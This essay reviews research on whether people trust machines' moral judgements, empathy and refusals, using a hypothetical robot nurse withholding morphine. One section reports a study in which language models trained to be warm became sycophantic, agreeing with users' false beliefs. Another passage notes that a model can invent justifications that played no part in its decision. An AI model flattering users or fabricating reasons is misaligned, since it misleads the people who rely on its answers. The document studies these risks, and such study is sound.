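People most trusted the adviser who never recommended killing, and least trusted the one who changed its mind for Julie. They didn't trust the adviser who responded to the number of lives any more than the one who always recommended killing. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% chose the one who always recommended killing. The most common choice for the human, at 38.2%, was the adviser who never recommended it.

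Myers and Everett conclude that people may be averse to machines because they expect them to be consistently utilitarian, not because they expect them to be erratic. This is less certain given the earlier of the two studies, which had no consistently utilitarian adviser and in which people thought the erratic adviser was the most likely to be an AI. Perhaps people imagine two ways a machine can go wrong, by following its calculations even to a terrible result or by producing nonsense, and choose whichever one the researchers offer them.

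### Following advice from a machine

People can think well of a machine's moral advice when they judge the advice itself. Aharoni and colleagues (2024) had people compare explanations of why certain acts were wrong, some written by GPT-4 and others by university students. Participants, who didn't know at first that GPT-4 had written any of them, rated its explanations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison, with the author of The Ethicist, an advice column in *The New York Times*. People rated a language model's advice as slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct than his.

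These results don't contradict Bigman and Gray, because people can like a piece of advice without wanting its author to make the decision. But the results make it harder to argue that people distrust machines because their moral reasoning sounds bad.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, then tested whether people change their minds after reading such advice. In one of the everyday dilemmas they used, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then find you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for keeping the promise and another for breaking it. Some of the 189 participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others read that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

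Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was unselfish. On a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. But who they thought had written the advice made no significant difference to how much it influenced them, though with so few participants, the study could have missed a small one.

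The second study gave some people good reason to distrust the adviser. In it, 490 people talked to a language model called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked how to deal with lazy teammates, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version's advice far lower. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible advice about a dilemma such as the laptop one. That advice changed people's answers about as much when it came from the useless version as when it came from the helpful one.

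In the third study, advice without reasons was about as persuasive as advice with them, which suggests that the earlier result did not come from people ignoring the source and considering the reasons. All 663 participants used the helpful version, which then recommended the selfish option. It gave some participants good reasons, while for others it just described the situation again. On average, these two groups moved 8.4 points towards the selfish option, though the description was not entirely neutral, since it called the higher price "a new opportunity". Another group got absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, and moved about 7 points the other way.

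Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a machine's moral advice if it seems good enough, without thinking much about the reasons behind it. The researchers find this worrying because people who defer to a machine do not learn to judge for themselves. But the dilemmas in the study were imaginary and the stakes were low. People might be much more careful about taking a machine's advice on a real and serious decision, such as whether to give a parent morphine.

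### Which explanation fits best?

People distrust moral decisions made by machines partly because machines lack feeling. The experiment with Colonel Jones shows that people care whether a decision-maker can feel, and people who sacrifice someone are more trusted if they find it hard. But the ability to think mattered about as much in Bigman and Gray's studies, and most people chose the unfeeling machine when it had a clearly better record. So Malle seems right that people prefer a judge who feels, though they sometimes accept an unfeeling one.

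Utilitarian calculation explains less of the gap between humans and machines. People trusted an AI that said killing is just wrong less than a human who said the same, so utilitarian advice can't be the only reason they distrust AI advisers. Myers and Everett could reply that people expected the AI to be utilitarian next time. In their studies, even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. But the gap was among the largest for parole decisions, which have little to do with sacrificing one person for several.

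This expectation of future disagreement is also the best evidence that people distrust machines because they find them unpredictable. People seem to treat good advice from a machine as more of a fluke than the same advice from a person. Such caution would make sense with a system they don't understand, especially if they have seen it do well only once. A robot nurse could gradually overcome this distrust by deciding well every night for a year, but not if people believe that only something with feelings should decide.

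People may distrust machines because nobody can hold them to account. This would fit several of the results, though none of these studies tested it. Most people accepted HealthComp as an adviser to a doctor, who would have to answer for the decision. People also blamed someone more for following an AI's advice, perhaps because they thought that person was using it to avoid responsibility. In the missile study by Malle and colleagues, people were less ready to see a machine as part of a chain of command. But people may have preferred HealthComp as an adviser because a doctor also has feelings and can catch its mistakes. Researchers could test the accountability explanation by telling some participants that the machine was in charge but a named person would answer for everything it did.

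People can also distrust an adviser and follow it anyway, as Landes and colleagues show, so ratings of trust are a poor guide to how much influence a machine will have. The ratings still have meaning, because Bigman and Gray asked who should decide about someone else's life, and people could sincerely object to a machine doing that while taking its advice about their own small problems. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite a study of trust in 20 AI systems in which both performance and perceived morality predicted overall trust. A person might follow a machine because it seems competent and still doubt that it means well.

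Some of these attitudes may already have changed. Bigman and Gray's participants were imagining a supercomputer in 2018, when hardly anyone had asked a machine for moral advice. Myers and Everett still found distrust several years later, when participants had access to ChatGPT, but they did not repeat the earlier questions about who should decide.

A hospital could compromise by letting the robot advise and a nurse decide, which is what most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted for Jason. But if a tired nurse treats the robot's advice as Landes's participants treated AdviceAI's, she will accept any recommendation about the morphine that doesn't look absurd. The robot would then make most of the decisions, even though the family would be reassured that a person was in charge.

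## Does displayed empathy make people trust a machine's moral judgement?

The way a robot talks to a patient may affect whether she trusts it, even if it only gives advice. Malle claims that people trust an empathic person far more than one who "coldly assesses a moral situation", even if the cold assessment is correct. He claims a robot could earn such trust by perceiving people's pain and speaking about it sympathetically. He thinks empathy matters especially when the person showing it may have caused the harm.

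These are separate claims, and Malle cites no experiment for either. The claim about humans has some indirect support from the studies of Colonel Jones and of people who found it hard to sacrifice someone.

The claim about robots needs its own evidence, because sympathetic words may count for less when a machine says them. When a human nurse says "I'm so sorry, that must hurt", the patient normally assumes that the nurse is sorry, but may not assume this of a robot. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. An expressive voice also did little to make HealthComp more acceptable.

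Malle's claim is about trust, but much of the research on machine empathy measures whether people feel heard. A patient feels heard by a robot nurse when it seems to understand her pain. She might also like its company, have moral trust in it, meaning that she believes it is honest and means well, or rely on it, for instance by agreeing to wait another hour for morphine because it advised her to. Each of these responses can occur without the others, so she could feel thoroughly understood and still ask for a human nurse.

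### A warm chatbot gives moral advice

Zhang and Zhao (2026) come closer than most to testing Malle's claim in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, because they varied both a chatbot's manner and its moral advice. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. The 447 participants, mostly young, urban and well-educated people in China, first spent about six minutes chatting with the bot about stress in their own lives. Some chatted with a warm bot, which was supportive and used caring language and emojis. Others chatted with a formal, logical and efficient bot, a style the researchers call competent.

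Each participant then read a moral dilemma. In one version people could be harmed but not killed, and in the other they could die. The bot gave either a utilitarian or a rule-based answer that the researchers had written in advance. Participants rated how far the bot seemed able to make moral choices and answer for them, how far it seemed to have moral emotions such as concern for others, and how trustworthy it was.

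The bot's manner made little difference on its own. When nobody could die, participants tended to attribute more moral emotion to the warm bot and find it more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, the competent bot did better, particularly if it gave the utilitarian answer. Participants then thought it was more capable of moral choice, and even of moral emotion, than the warm bot. Zhang told Dolan that "a trustworthy AI is not necessarily the warmest AI", and that its style needs to fit the situation.

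This limits Malle's claim, but it is less clear whether it reverses the claim when the stakes are high. Dolan reports the high-stakes result for the two ratings of the bot's mind, but does not say outright that participants also trusted the competent bot more. He also gives no effect sizes. Each of the eight combinations of style, severity and answer had only about 56 participants, which is few for detecting interactions among the three factors.

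The low-stakes result has a different problem, because Zhang and Zhao's measure of trust combined competence, integrity and benevolence. A bot that has just expressed care will seem more benevolent almost by definition, so its overall score could rise even if nobody thought it more honest or principled. Researchers could avoid this by reporting the three parts separately, or by using the 16-item version of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, which has no items about kindness.

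The experiment also differs from the case Malle describes, where someone responds to the plight of the people in the moral situation. As Dolan tells it, the bot showed warmth while discussing the participant's own stress, before the dilemma came up. A doctor can be charming to a visitor but indifferent to the patient, so the visitor has good reason not to treat the charm as evidence about the doctor's ethics. The participants may have reasoned the same way about the bot.

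People may have seen the competent bot's formality as a sign that it took a life-and-death question seriously, rather than as coldness. A bot that had been sending emojis a few minutes earlier could have seemed frivolous. If so, people were still looking for concern, and found it in the formal style.

The ratings of moral emotion fit this reading. Participants attributed slightly more moral emotion to the bot when it accepted harm to one person to save more people, compared with when it refused. Zhang suggests that they may have taken the answer as concern for the people it would save. The result is some evidence that people don't always see utilitarian judges as cold, though they may attribute concern to a judge without trusting it.

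People may also treat competence as a sign of good morals. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence, an inference they call an apparent misconception. A bot that sounds clever might therefore seem more ethical even if it has shown no concern for anyone. That would be a bad reason to trust a robot nurse, since a machine can be intelligent and still make bad moral judgements.

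The morphine case has features of both sides of Zhang and Zhao's division. The patient's pain calls for sympathy, while the risk that another dose will stop her breathing makes it a matter of life and death. Given their results, the robot should probably be warm when it asks about her pain, and plain and precise when it explains the danger. This is a guess, because they did not test a bot that changed its manner partway through.

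### What happens when people learn who wrote the message

Researchers know much more about whether messages from AI make people feel cared for. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and got a response from either a person or an AI system. The researchers also varied what they told participants about the source, so some people read an AI's message believing a human had written it.

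The AI's messages made people feel more heard than the human ones did. People also rated them more accurate and felt more connected to whoever had written them. But USC Marshall, the business school where the researchers worked, reports that people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that people who got accurately labelled messages in that experiment felt equally heard by the human and the AI.

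Rubin, Li and colleagues looked at the label in more detail in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. The main result, according to a 2025 summary by the Hebrew University, was that people rated identical AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them.

Even a suspicion that AI was involved may make a message seem less empathetic. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which AI wrote all the messages but some were labelled as human. The more a participant suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI for editing, the less empathetic the message seemed.

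Of these ratings, authenticity is the closest to moral trust, because "genuine" is an item in Malle and Ullman's questionnaire. The AI label therefore probably reduces part of what Malle means by moral trust. This would be hard to avoid with a robot nurse, because patients can see that it is a machine, whereas a chatbot's messages can pass for a person's if nobody mentions the source. The useful results for robots are therefore those in which people knew they were dealing with AI.

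### Is the problem really a lack of feeling?

People may value sympathy because somebody feels it, and so lose interest when nobody does. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* suggests that this explains only part of the label effect. In its first study, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as written by a human, an AI, or a human together with an AI.

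People rated the advice as 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the "human" version would rate it as more empathic than a random reader of the "AI" version would about 58% of the time. But people also rated the "AI" version as less reliable, by almost the same amount (0.28). They found both versions equally easy to understand.

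The label lowered people's ratings of reliability more than it should have if they objected only to missing feelings. They may have doubted medical advice from AI in general, or their view of its empathy may have influenced their other judgements of it. In either case, more sympathetic wording would address only one symptom of their distrust.

People rated advice labelled as coming from a human working with an AI no higher for empathy or reliability than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. This is surprising because most of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted a doctor to decide with HealthComp's help. Perhaps people like AI helping a doctor to decide but dislike it helping a doctor to talk to them. If so, having a nurse approve a hospital robot's messages might make the messages safer without making them seem more caring.

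In Ovsyannikova's experiments, however, outside observers rated AI messages as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew which were which. This held even when trained crisis responders wrote the human messages. These results don't directly contradict those of Rubin's group, which compared labels on identical messages. Ovsyannikova's group compared messages with different words, and in that case a label can lower the AI's score and still leave it higher than the human's.

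The observers were also judging sympathy for somebody else. It is easy to admire the wording of a condolence card that you didn't need. Wenger and colleagues mention another study with this limitation, in which medical professionals compared doctors' answers on a Reddit forum with an AI's answers to the same questions. They preferred the AI in 78.6% of 585 cases and found it more empathetic, but none of them was the worried person who had asked. (A doctor answering strangers on Reddit may not be showing her best bedside manner, either.)

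People's reactions may also change with time. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe research in which people who disclosed their feelings over a 25-minute conversation benefited emotionally whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI. A robot nurse that spoke to the same patient every evening might therefore overcome the AI label better than a single message can. Still, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe the wider evidence as conflicting, with some studies finding that social behaviour from AI feels unfulfilling or inappropriate and others finding that people respond to it meaningfully.

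### People prefer human sympathy even when they rate it lower

Wenger and colleagues let participants choose their source of sympathy, whereas most of these experiments assigned one. In one scenario, participants imagined going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding an ambulance at the house because he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a sympathetic response that really came from that source, and rated it.

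The first three studies had 152, 196 and 195 participants. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human responses in the first two, which may have been easy for the AI to outperform. The third used human responses that earlier raters had considered highly empathetic or that trained crisis responders had written. In the fourth, participants used difficult experiences from their own lives instead of imagined ones.

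Across the studies, people chose human sympathy significantly more often. But when they chose the AI, they rated its responses as better, felt more heard and thought it had made more effort.

People rated only the responses they had chosen to receive, so the AI's high scores come disproportionately from people who were willing to try it. Anyone who disliked AI sympathy enough never to pick that deck gave it no ratings. A hospital patient may not be able to choose between a human nurse and a robot, and the patients who would have avoided the robot are the most likely to resent its sympathy.

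If people only wanted the best-written message, they should have learned to prefer the AI deck after a few rounds, but they didn't. Many people probably want another person to know what has happened to them, which a well-written message from a machine doesn't provide. This suggests that displayed empathy can make people feel heard without making them want the machine in a human's place.

None of these studies measured whether people expected the writer to judge a moral question well. A patient who feels understood by the robot may be more willing to believe it when it says she must wait for the doctor, or she may just think it is very good at sounding sympathetic. The results on feeling heard are compatible with both reactions.

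### Robots in the room

A robot can show concern with its face, posture and actions as well as its words. Iolanda Leite and colleagues (2013) tested this with the iCat, a robot with a cartoon cat's face, which watched two people play chess. It reacted with empathy to one player and neutrally to the other. The players shown empathy thought it was friendlier. This is evidence about how much people like a robot, and they may like one without trusting its moral judgement.

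Henriette Cramer and colleagues (2010) showed 133 people videos of a robot responding to a person in a good or bad situation. The robot responded with suitable empathy, neutrally, or as though the person had the opposite feelings. People trusted the robot less when its empathy did not match the person's feelings.

So a sympathetic robot takes a risk that a neutral one avoids. If the robot nurse mistakes the patient's fear for pain, or congratulates her on a quiet night when she was in agony, it shows that it doesn't understand her, and she would have good reason to doubt its advice too. Malle includes perceiving the person's plight among the things the robot must do, and this experiment suggests that he was right to.

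What people believe about one of a robot's traits may also affect what they believe about its others. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024), Banks showed 422 Americans a video of Ray, a human-sized robot, introducing itself. Before the video, participants read a statement that affirmed or denied one of four claims: that Ray had a mind, could be moral, could be harmed, or was trustworthy. They then rated Ray on all four.

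People who had read a positive statement gave higher ratings in general, and it made no reliable difference which of the four qualities the statement was about. The four ratings were also positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.17 and 0.51, so one rating accounted for between 3% and 26% of the variation in another. First impressions of a robot's mind, morals and trustworthiness therefore overlap but are largely distinct.

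If sympathetic speech makes a robot seem to have a mind, people might therefore assume that it is also moral and trustworthy. But Banks did not vary how much empathy Ray showed, and nearly all the average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale. When she repeated a later version of the experiment with the robot physically present, the overlap between the judgements became unstable. Meeting a robot in person may give people more information, so that they judge these qualities separately. We therefore can't assume that results from chatbots and videos apply to robots on a hospital ward.

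### The cost of training a model to be warm

A designer might train the robot nurse's language model to sound more caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else such training changes. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer, with strict instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten responses.

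The warm models and the originals answered the same questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on the medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, so an increase of several points was often large relative to the original rate.

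Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence or two to each question. In some versions, the user expressed an emotion or said something about their relationship with the model. In others, the user proposed a wrong answer.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
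| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The researchers illustrate the problem with a user who feels down about everything and thinks that the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

The researchers also checked whether something other than warmth could explain the errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, and all five did so in mathematics, so the training had not made them generally less capable. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their responses were shorter, but adjusting for length barely reduced the gap in errors. The researchers then trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise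 and emotionally neutral. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better.

This is strong evidence that training for warmth caused the errors, at least with this method. The reason is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns kindness from human writing may learn this habit too. The people who rate models' answers during training may also reward warmth over correctness. The training examples were meant to preserve every fact, so the models seem to have learned an unintended association between warmth and agreement.

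A miserable patient might tell a robot nurse, "I've only had one dose today, so another can't hurt," when her chart shows that she has had three. The robot would then have to contradict an unhappy person about a medical fact, which is the situation where the warm models made the most extra mistakes. A robot that agreed with her would seem kinder than one that corrected her, but the extra dose might kill her.

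The experiment tested factual answers, mostly ones with a clear right and wrong, and moral judgement takes more than getting facts right. But a moral judgement based on a mistake about the facts, such as the number of doses or what Sharon knew about the shirt, is likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also found early signs that warm models agree too readily with people who ask for personal advice. Such advice is closer to moral judgement, because someone who has treated a friend badly often wants to hear that it was reasonable.

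This finding is limited by the models tested, GPT-4o and others of its generation, which companies have since replaced. A large developer may also use more careful training. The researchers don't claim that every way of producing warmth has this effect. When they instructed three of the models to be warm instead of training them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, though it still reached 14 points for one model when users stated wrong beliefs.

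A designer could try to avoid the problem by having one model decide what the robot should do and say, and another phrase it kindly. The researchers' own method gives some reason for optimism, since they had GPT-4o rewrite thousands of responses in this way and checked a sample of 50 against the originals. But someone would have to test whether the second model ever turned "you can't have any more morphine yet" into something the patient could take as a yes. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Humans can combine warmth and honesty, as good nurses regularly do when they contradict people kindly.

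### Which form of Malle's claim survives?

There is little evidence that people will trust a sympathetic machine far more than a cold one that judges correctly. In Zhang and Zhao's experiment, the warm bot gained trust only when the stakes were low, and the measure of trust partly rewarded warmth itself. Neither answer to the dilemma was clearly correct, so the experiment also could not show whether people would prefer a kind machine to one that was cold and right. Some people chose HealthComp over a less successful doctor, which suggests that a good enough record can outweigh coldness.

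A more modest claim is that a robot probably gains some trust when its manner fits the situation. Cramer's experiment suggests that it loses trust when it misreads a person's distress. The right manner will vary, since the patient may want sympathy when the robot asks how she feels, but an exact account of the risks when it tells her to wait. On this view, displayed empathy helps because it shows that the robot has recognised something morally important, while too much empathy, or the wrong kind, shows that the robot has missed it.

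We know least about whether displayed empathy makes people rely on a machine's moral advice. Landes and colleagues found that people followed AdviceAI's moral advice even after it had recommended interpretive dance, so people may follow a machine's advice without trusting it much. If warmth makes people rely on a robot more, and training for warmth makes it agree with their mistakes, a sympathetic robot could do more harm than a cold one. None of these studies followed both effects in the same people, so we can't say how often this would happen.

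Malle could fairly object that most of the experiments tested a weaker kind of empathy than he had in mind. He says a robot's sympathetic words should not be mere scripts, and that the robot must somehow show that it values things and cares about certain outcomes. Zhang and Zhao's bot gave a prepared answer, and HealthComp just said it had emotions. Neither machine could do anything for the person it was talking to.

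After telling the patient that it was sorry, a robot nurse could call the doctor again, look for another one, move her pillow and come back in ten minutes to check her breathing, as it had said it would. This might not amount to caring, but it would give her better grounds for trust than a sympathetic voice alone. It would also make the comparison with a cold robot harder to interpret, because a robot that did all this in a flat voice might also earn her trust.

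## How should a robot justify, refuse and criticise?

If the robot nurse decides to withhold the morphine, it still has to tell the patient, who may ask why, accuse it of cruelty or order it to open the cabinet anyway. Malle and Scheutz treat moral communication as a separate capacity because morality's most important social function is to let people regulate each other's behaviour, which they can't do by judging in silence.

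### Reasons and causes

People expect a robot to give a reason for what it does on purpose and a cause for what it does by accident. If it shouts on a ward where patients are asleep, it should give a reason that justifies shouting, such as that a patient has stopped breathing. If it drops a tray, it should give a cause that excuses the accident, such as a wet handle. A cause like "My speaker was set to a high volume" does not justify deliberately waking twenty people, and a reason cannot explain an accident, because an accident has no purpose. To give the right kind of explanation, the robot needs a record of what it planned, so that it can tell its intended actions from its accidents.

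An excuse also depends on whether the robot could and should have prevented the accident. If the staff had warned the robot about wet handles that morning, the wet handle would explain the dropped tray but not excuse it. Malle and Scheutz expect this kind of reasoning to be extremely hard for a machine unless designers limit the possibilities it has to consider.

A robot that is at fault probably shouldn't deny it. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory study. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two, whether the robot had been incompetent or had acted without integrity. Lapses of integrity did more harm to moral trust, while incompetence affected performance trust. So a robot that drops a tray should mainly make patients doubt its grip, but if it denies dropping it, they might doubt its honesty too.

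### Do justifications work better than explanations?

A robot explains an action by saying why it acted, and justifies it by also saying which norm or value the action upheld. If a robot refuses to give someone another dose, "Nobody has approved another dose" only explains the refusal, while "Another dose could stop your breathing, and I have to protect your life first" also justifies it.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on robots that violate a norm. Justifications reduced people's moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did. They helped even when participants morally disagreed with the robot's action. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues describe a similar result from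 Malle and Phillips's (2023) study of robots in moral dilemmas. Justifications based on moral principles, unlike explanations that correctly stated the cause, preserved trust and reduced blame.

People may trust a robot more after it defends a choice they think is wrong. The proposed explanation is that they make two judgements at once. They blame the robot for this violation, but they also credit it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions. The patient's daughter might think the robot should have given the morphine, yet be relieved to learn that it had considered her mother's breathing. We often think this way about colleagues whose decisions we disagree with.

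With so many participants and a successful replication, the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But even small differences can show up in a sample this large, so a hospital can't tell from the result how much trust a justification would win back.

The result also tempts designers to let robots invent justifications, since a language model can make up a considerate reason that played no part in the decision. If people trust a robot more when it gives a justification, and can't check whether the justification is true, they will trust a robot that is good at justifying itself more than they should.

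### Robots as moral advisers

Researchers have also let people put moral questions to Delphi, the early system for giving moral verdicts, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. Participants gave both versions high scores for moral competence and considered them trustworthy. However, Delphi fell short by not justifying its verdicts, and participants were hesitant to rely on such systems in future.

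The missing justifications may have caused the hesitation, but researchers would need to compare Delphi with a version that gives justifications to show this. The AdviceAI experiments are a reason for doubt, because people followed advice about as readily without reasons as with them. Justifications may affect what people think of an adviser more than whether they follow its advice.

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) uses the scenario of the runaway train in the mine again. This time the repairman has to decide whether to switch the train, and he asks a human or robot assistant for advice. The researchers recruited 555 people but excluded many, including the 39% of the robot group who said that blaming a robot made no sense. This left 71 to 77 people in each of the four groups.

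The robot got more blame than the human for advising the repairman to leave the train alone (5.3 versus 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10). For advising him to switch it, the robot got 4.2 and the human 3.3, but that difference is too small to be conclusive. So robots seem to get extra blame for advising someone else to do nothing, as they do for doing nothing themselves.

People had more performance trust in a robot that recommended switching the train, which was the more popular advice, than in a human who recommended the same (5.2 against 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 7). But they had less moral trust in the robot whatever it recommended, with an average of 3.7 against 4.5 for the human. The assistants in the story gave no reasons for their advice, so a justification might have narrowed the gap in moral trust.

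### Questions that sound like consent

A robot can also give the wrong moral impression without expressing any judgement. Many robots ask for clarification as soon as an instruction is ambiguous, before they consider whether they should obey it. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, give the example of someone who orders a robot to punch "the student" when there are two students, Alice and Bob. If the robot asks which one, it seems willing to punch at least one of them. Even if it then refuses to punch Alice, it has not ruled out punching Bob.

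They explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which cooperative speakers ask only for information that is relevant and necessary. A robot that would refuse either way doesn't need the answer, so when a robot asks, people infer that it might obey. Earlier studies by the same group found that such questions also made people consider the act more permissible.

Their solution is to have the robot simulate every plausible meaning of the instruction before it answers, and check whether each one is possible and permitted. What it does next depends on how many acceptable meanings are left:

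- If there are none, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.
- If there is one, it states that it assumes this is what the person meant, and does it.
- If there are several, it asks which of those the person meant and leaves out the rest.

To test this, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office with a robot decides that he deserves a bonus and asks it to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

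People thought the robot that refused was more intelligent and that its reply was more appropriate. They were also less likely to think that the robot considered the theft permissible, as expected, since it had just said that stealing was forbidden. More importantly, they themselves rated the theft as less permissible. The data were about 19 times more likely if the refusal lowered these ratings than if it made no difference.

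This is worrying because a badly timed question from a robot could affect what people think is right. But no group watched the video without a reply, so the experiment can't show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it. Jackson and Williams accept that either is possible.

The second rule would also need changing for a hospital. If a tired doctor asks for "the vial" and only one of the two vials on the trolley is permitted, the robot would assume he meant that one and fetch it. But he might have meant a third vial that the robot couldn't see. Jackson and Williams suggest the robot wait for confirmation where a wrong assumption could have serious consequences, and with opioids it should always wait.

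### What a refusal should contain

Sometimes a robot has both a moral and a practical reason to refuse. If it gives only the practical reason, it suggests that it would obey if it could. If it gives only the moral one, people may overestimate what it can do.

Hanson and colleagues tested which reasons people prefer to hear when a robot refuses a request. In their videos, someone asks a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabby, who is asleep. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each of the 97 participants saw three of the nine possible requests and picked the best of four refusals for each.

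| What the robot gave as its reason | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| None ("I cannot do that") | 20 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |

People wanted a moral reason almost 90% of the time. Surprisingly, this didn't depend on whether the cup held hot coffee or was empty, or on whether the robot was likely to miss. Participants disagreed about whether to add the practical reason. Some thought it would discourage people from asking again, while others thought the robot's accuracy was irrelevant to whether it should throw coffee at somebody.

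The researchers had told participants beforehand what the robot could do, so the practical reason gave them little new information. Patients usually won't know what the robot can do, so the practical reason may be more useful to them. People might also want a shorter answer in an emergency.

### How strongly a refusal should be worded

People often soften a refusal with hints or friendliness. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, tested whether robots should do the same. Their 200 participants watched short videos in which Riley and Sam build circuits with a robot that keeps their score and gives out the codes for their pay. While Sam is in the bathroom, Riley makes an improper request involving tampering with the pay codes, cheating, bullying Sam or pranking him. The robot replies in one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

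| Style of reply | Harshness | Likely to be effective | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Direct but formal, with apologies or appeals to rules | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar, as if to a friend | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants found the formal reply the most polite and appropriate, and expected it to work about as well as the blunt one. Friendly replies and hints did worse on both counts. One participant complained that some of the robot's replies were neither a yes nor a no. A robot nurse should therefore refuse an improper order clearly, rather than with a remark like "Well, aren't we all tired tonight?"

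Mott and colleagues recommend that robots always be direct but become blunter when the violation is more serious. Their results support being direct better than they support adjusting bluntness to the violation. They found no clear sign that the best style depended on what Riley had asked for, and the formal reply did well in general. But participants on average thought the replies to tampering with pay codes were too polite, so people may want a stronger response to a serious violation.

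Some participants cared less about the robot's wording than about who else would hear of the request. About 20 mentioned data and surveillance, and 16 asked about the robot's authority over the people it worked with. One wanted the robot to warn employees about who was monitoring its data "rather than cold responses to each request." If a nurse asks the robot to skip a safety check, it should refuse politely and also tell her whether it will report her.

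### Cold criticism and angry criticism

Malle has made two claims about the tone of moral criticism that seem to conflict. He and Scheutz warn that a robot could upset people by judging coldly, for example by remarking that a man "deserves a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child in the face. People expect members of a community to criticise violations with suitable concern or outrage. If a robot doesn't, its flat tone may violate a norm too, and people may think something is wrong with the robot as a judge. But Malle also hopes robots could criticise without the anger that tends to make people defensive.

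Both claims can be true because they concern different listeners. In the example of the child, the robot is talking to a partner about somebody else. The partner wants to know that the robot takes the violence seriously. The man who hit the child is more likely to listen if the robot doesn't shout at him.

A robot can also show concern without showing anger. If it had to raise the missed afternoon dose with the day nurse, it could say, "She was in severe pain for three hours because she missed a dose. Do you know what happened?" This makes clear that the patient's suffering matters and gives the nurse a chance to explain. On Voiklis and colleagues' map of moral criticism, it would be mild criticism made to the nurse's face.

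Mott's experiment gives each claim some indirect support. The success of the formal reply suggests a robot can be effective without being harsh, and the complaint about overly polite replies suggests it can be too mild. But nobody in the experiment heard an angry robot, and the participants were watching Riley, not being criticised themselves. A better test would have a robot criticise someone calmly, angrily or with concern, and ask both that person and a bystander what they thought of it.

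People may also not believe a robot that claims to be outraged. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, had 292 people imagine that a human or a robot offered them a cookie, in some cases with $2 for eating it. The human or robot explained that it had cookies left over from a meal with friends. On a seven-point scale, people rated this story 5.45 for plausibility when it came from the human and 2.75 when it came from the robot. (It is a little surprising that the robot scored that high.)

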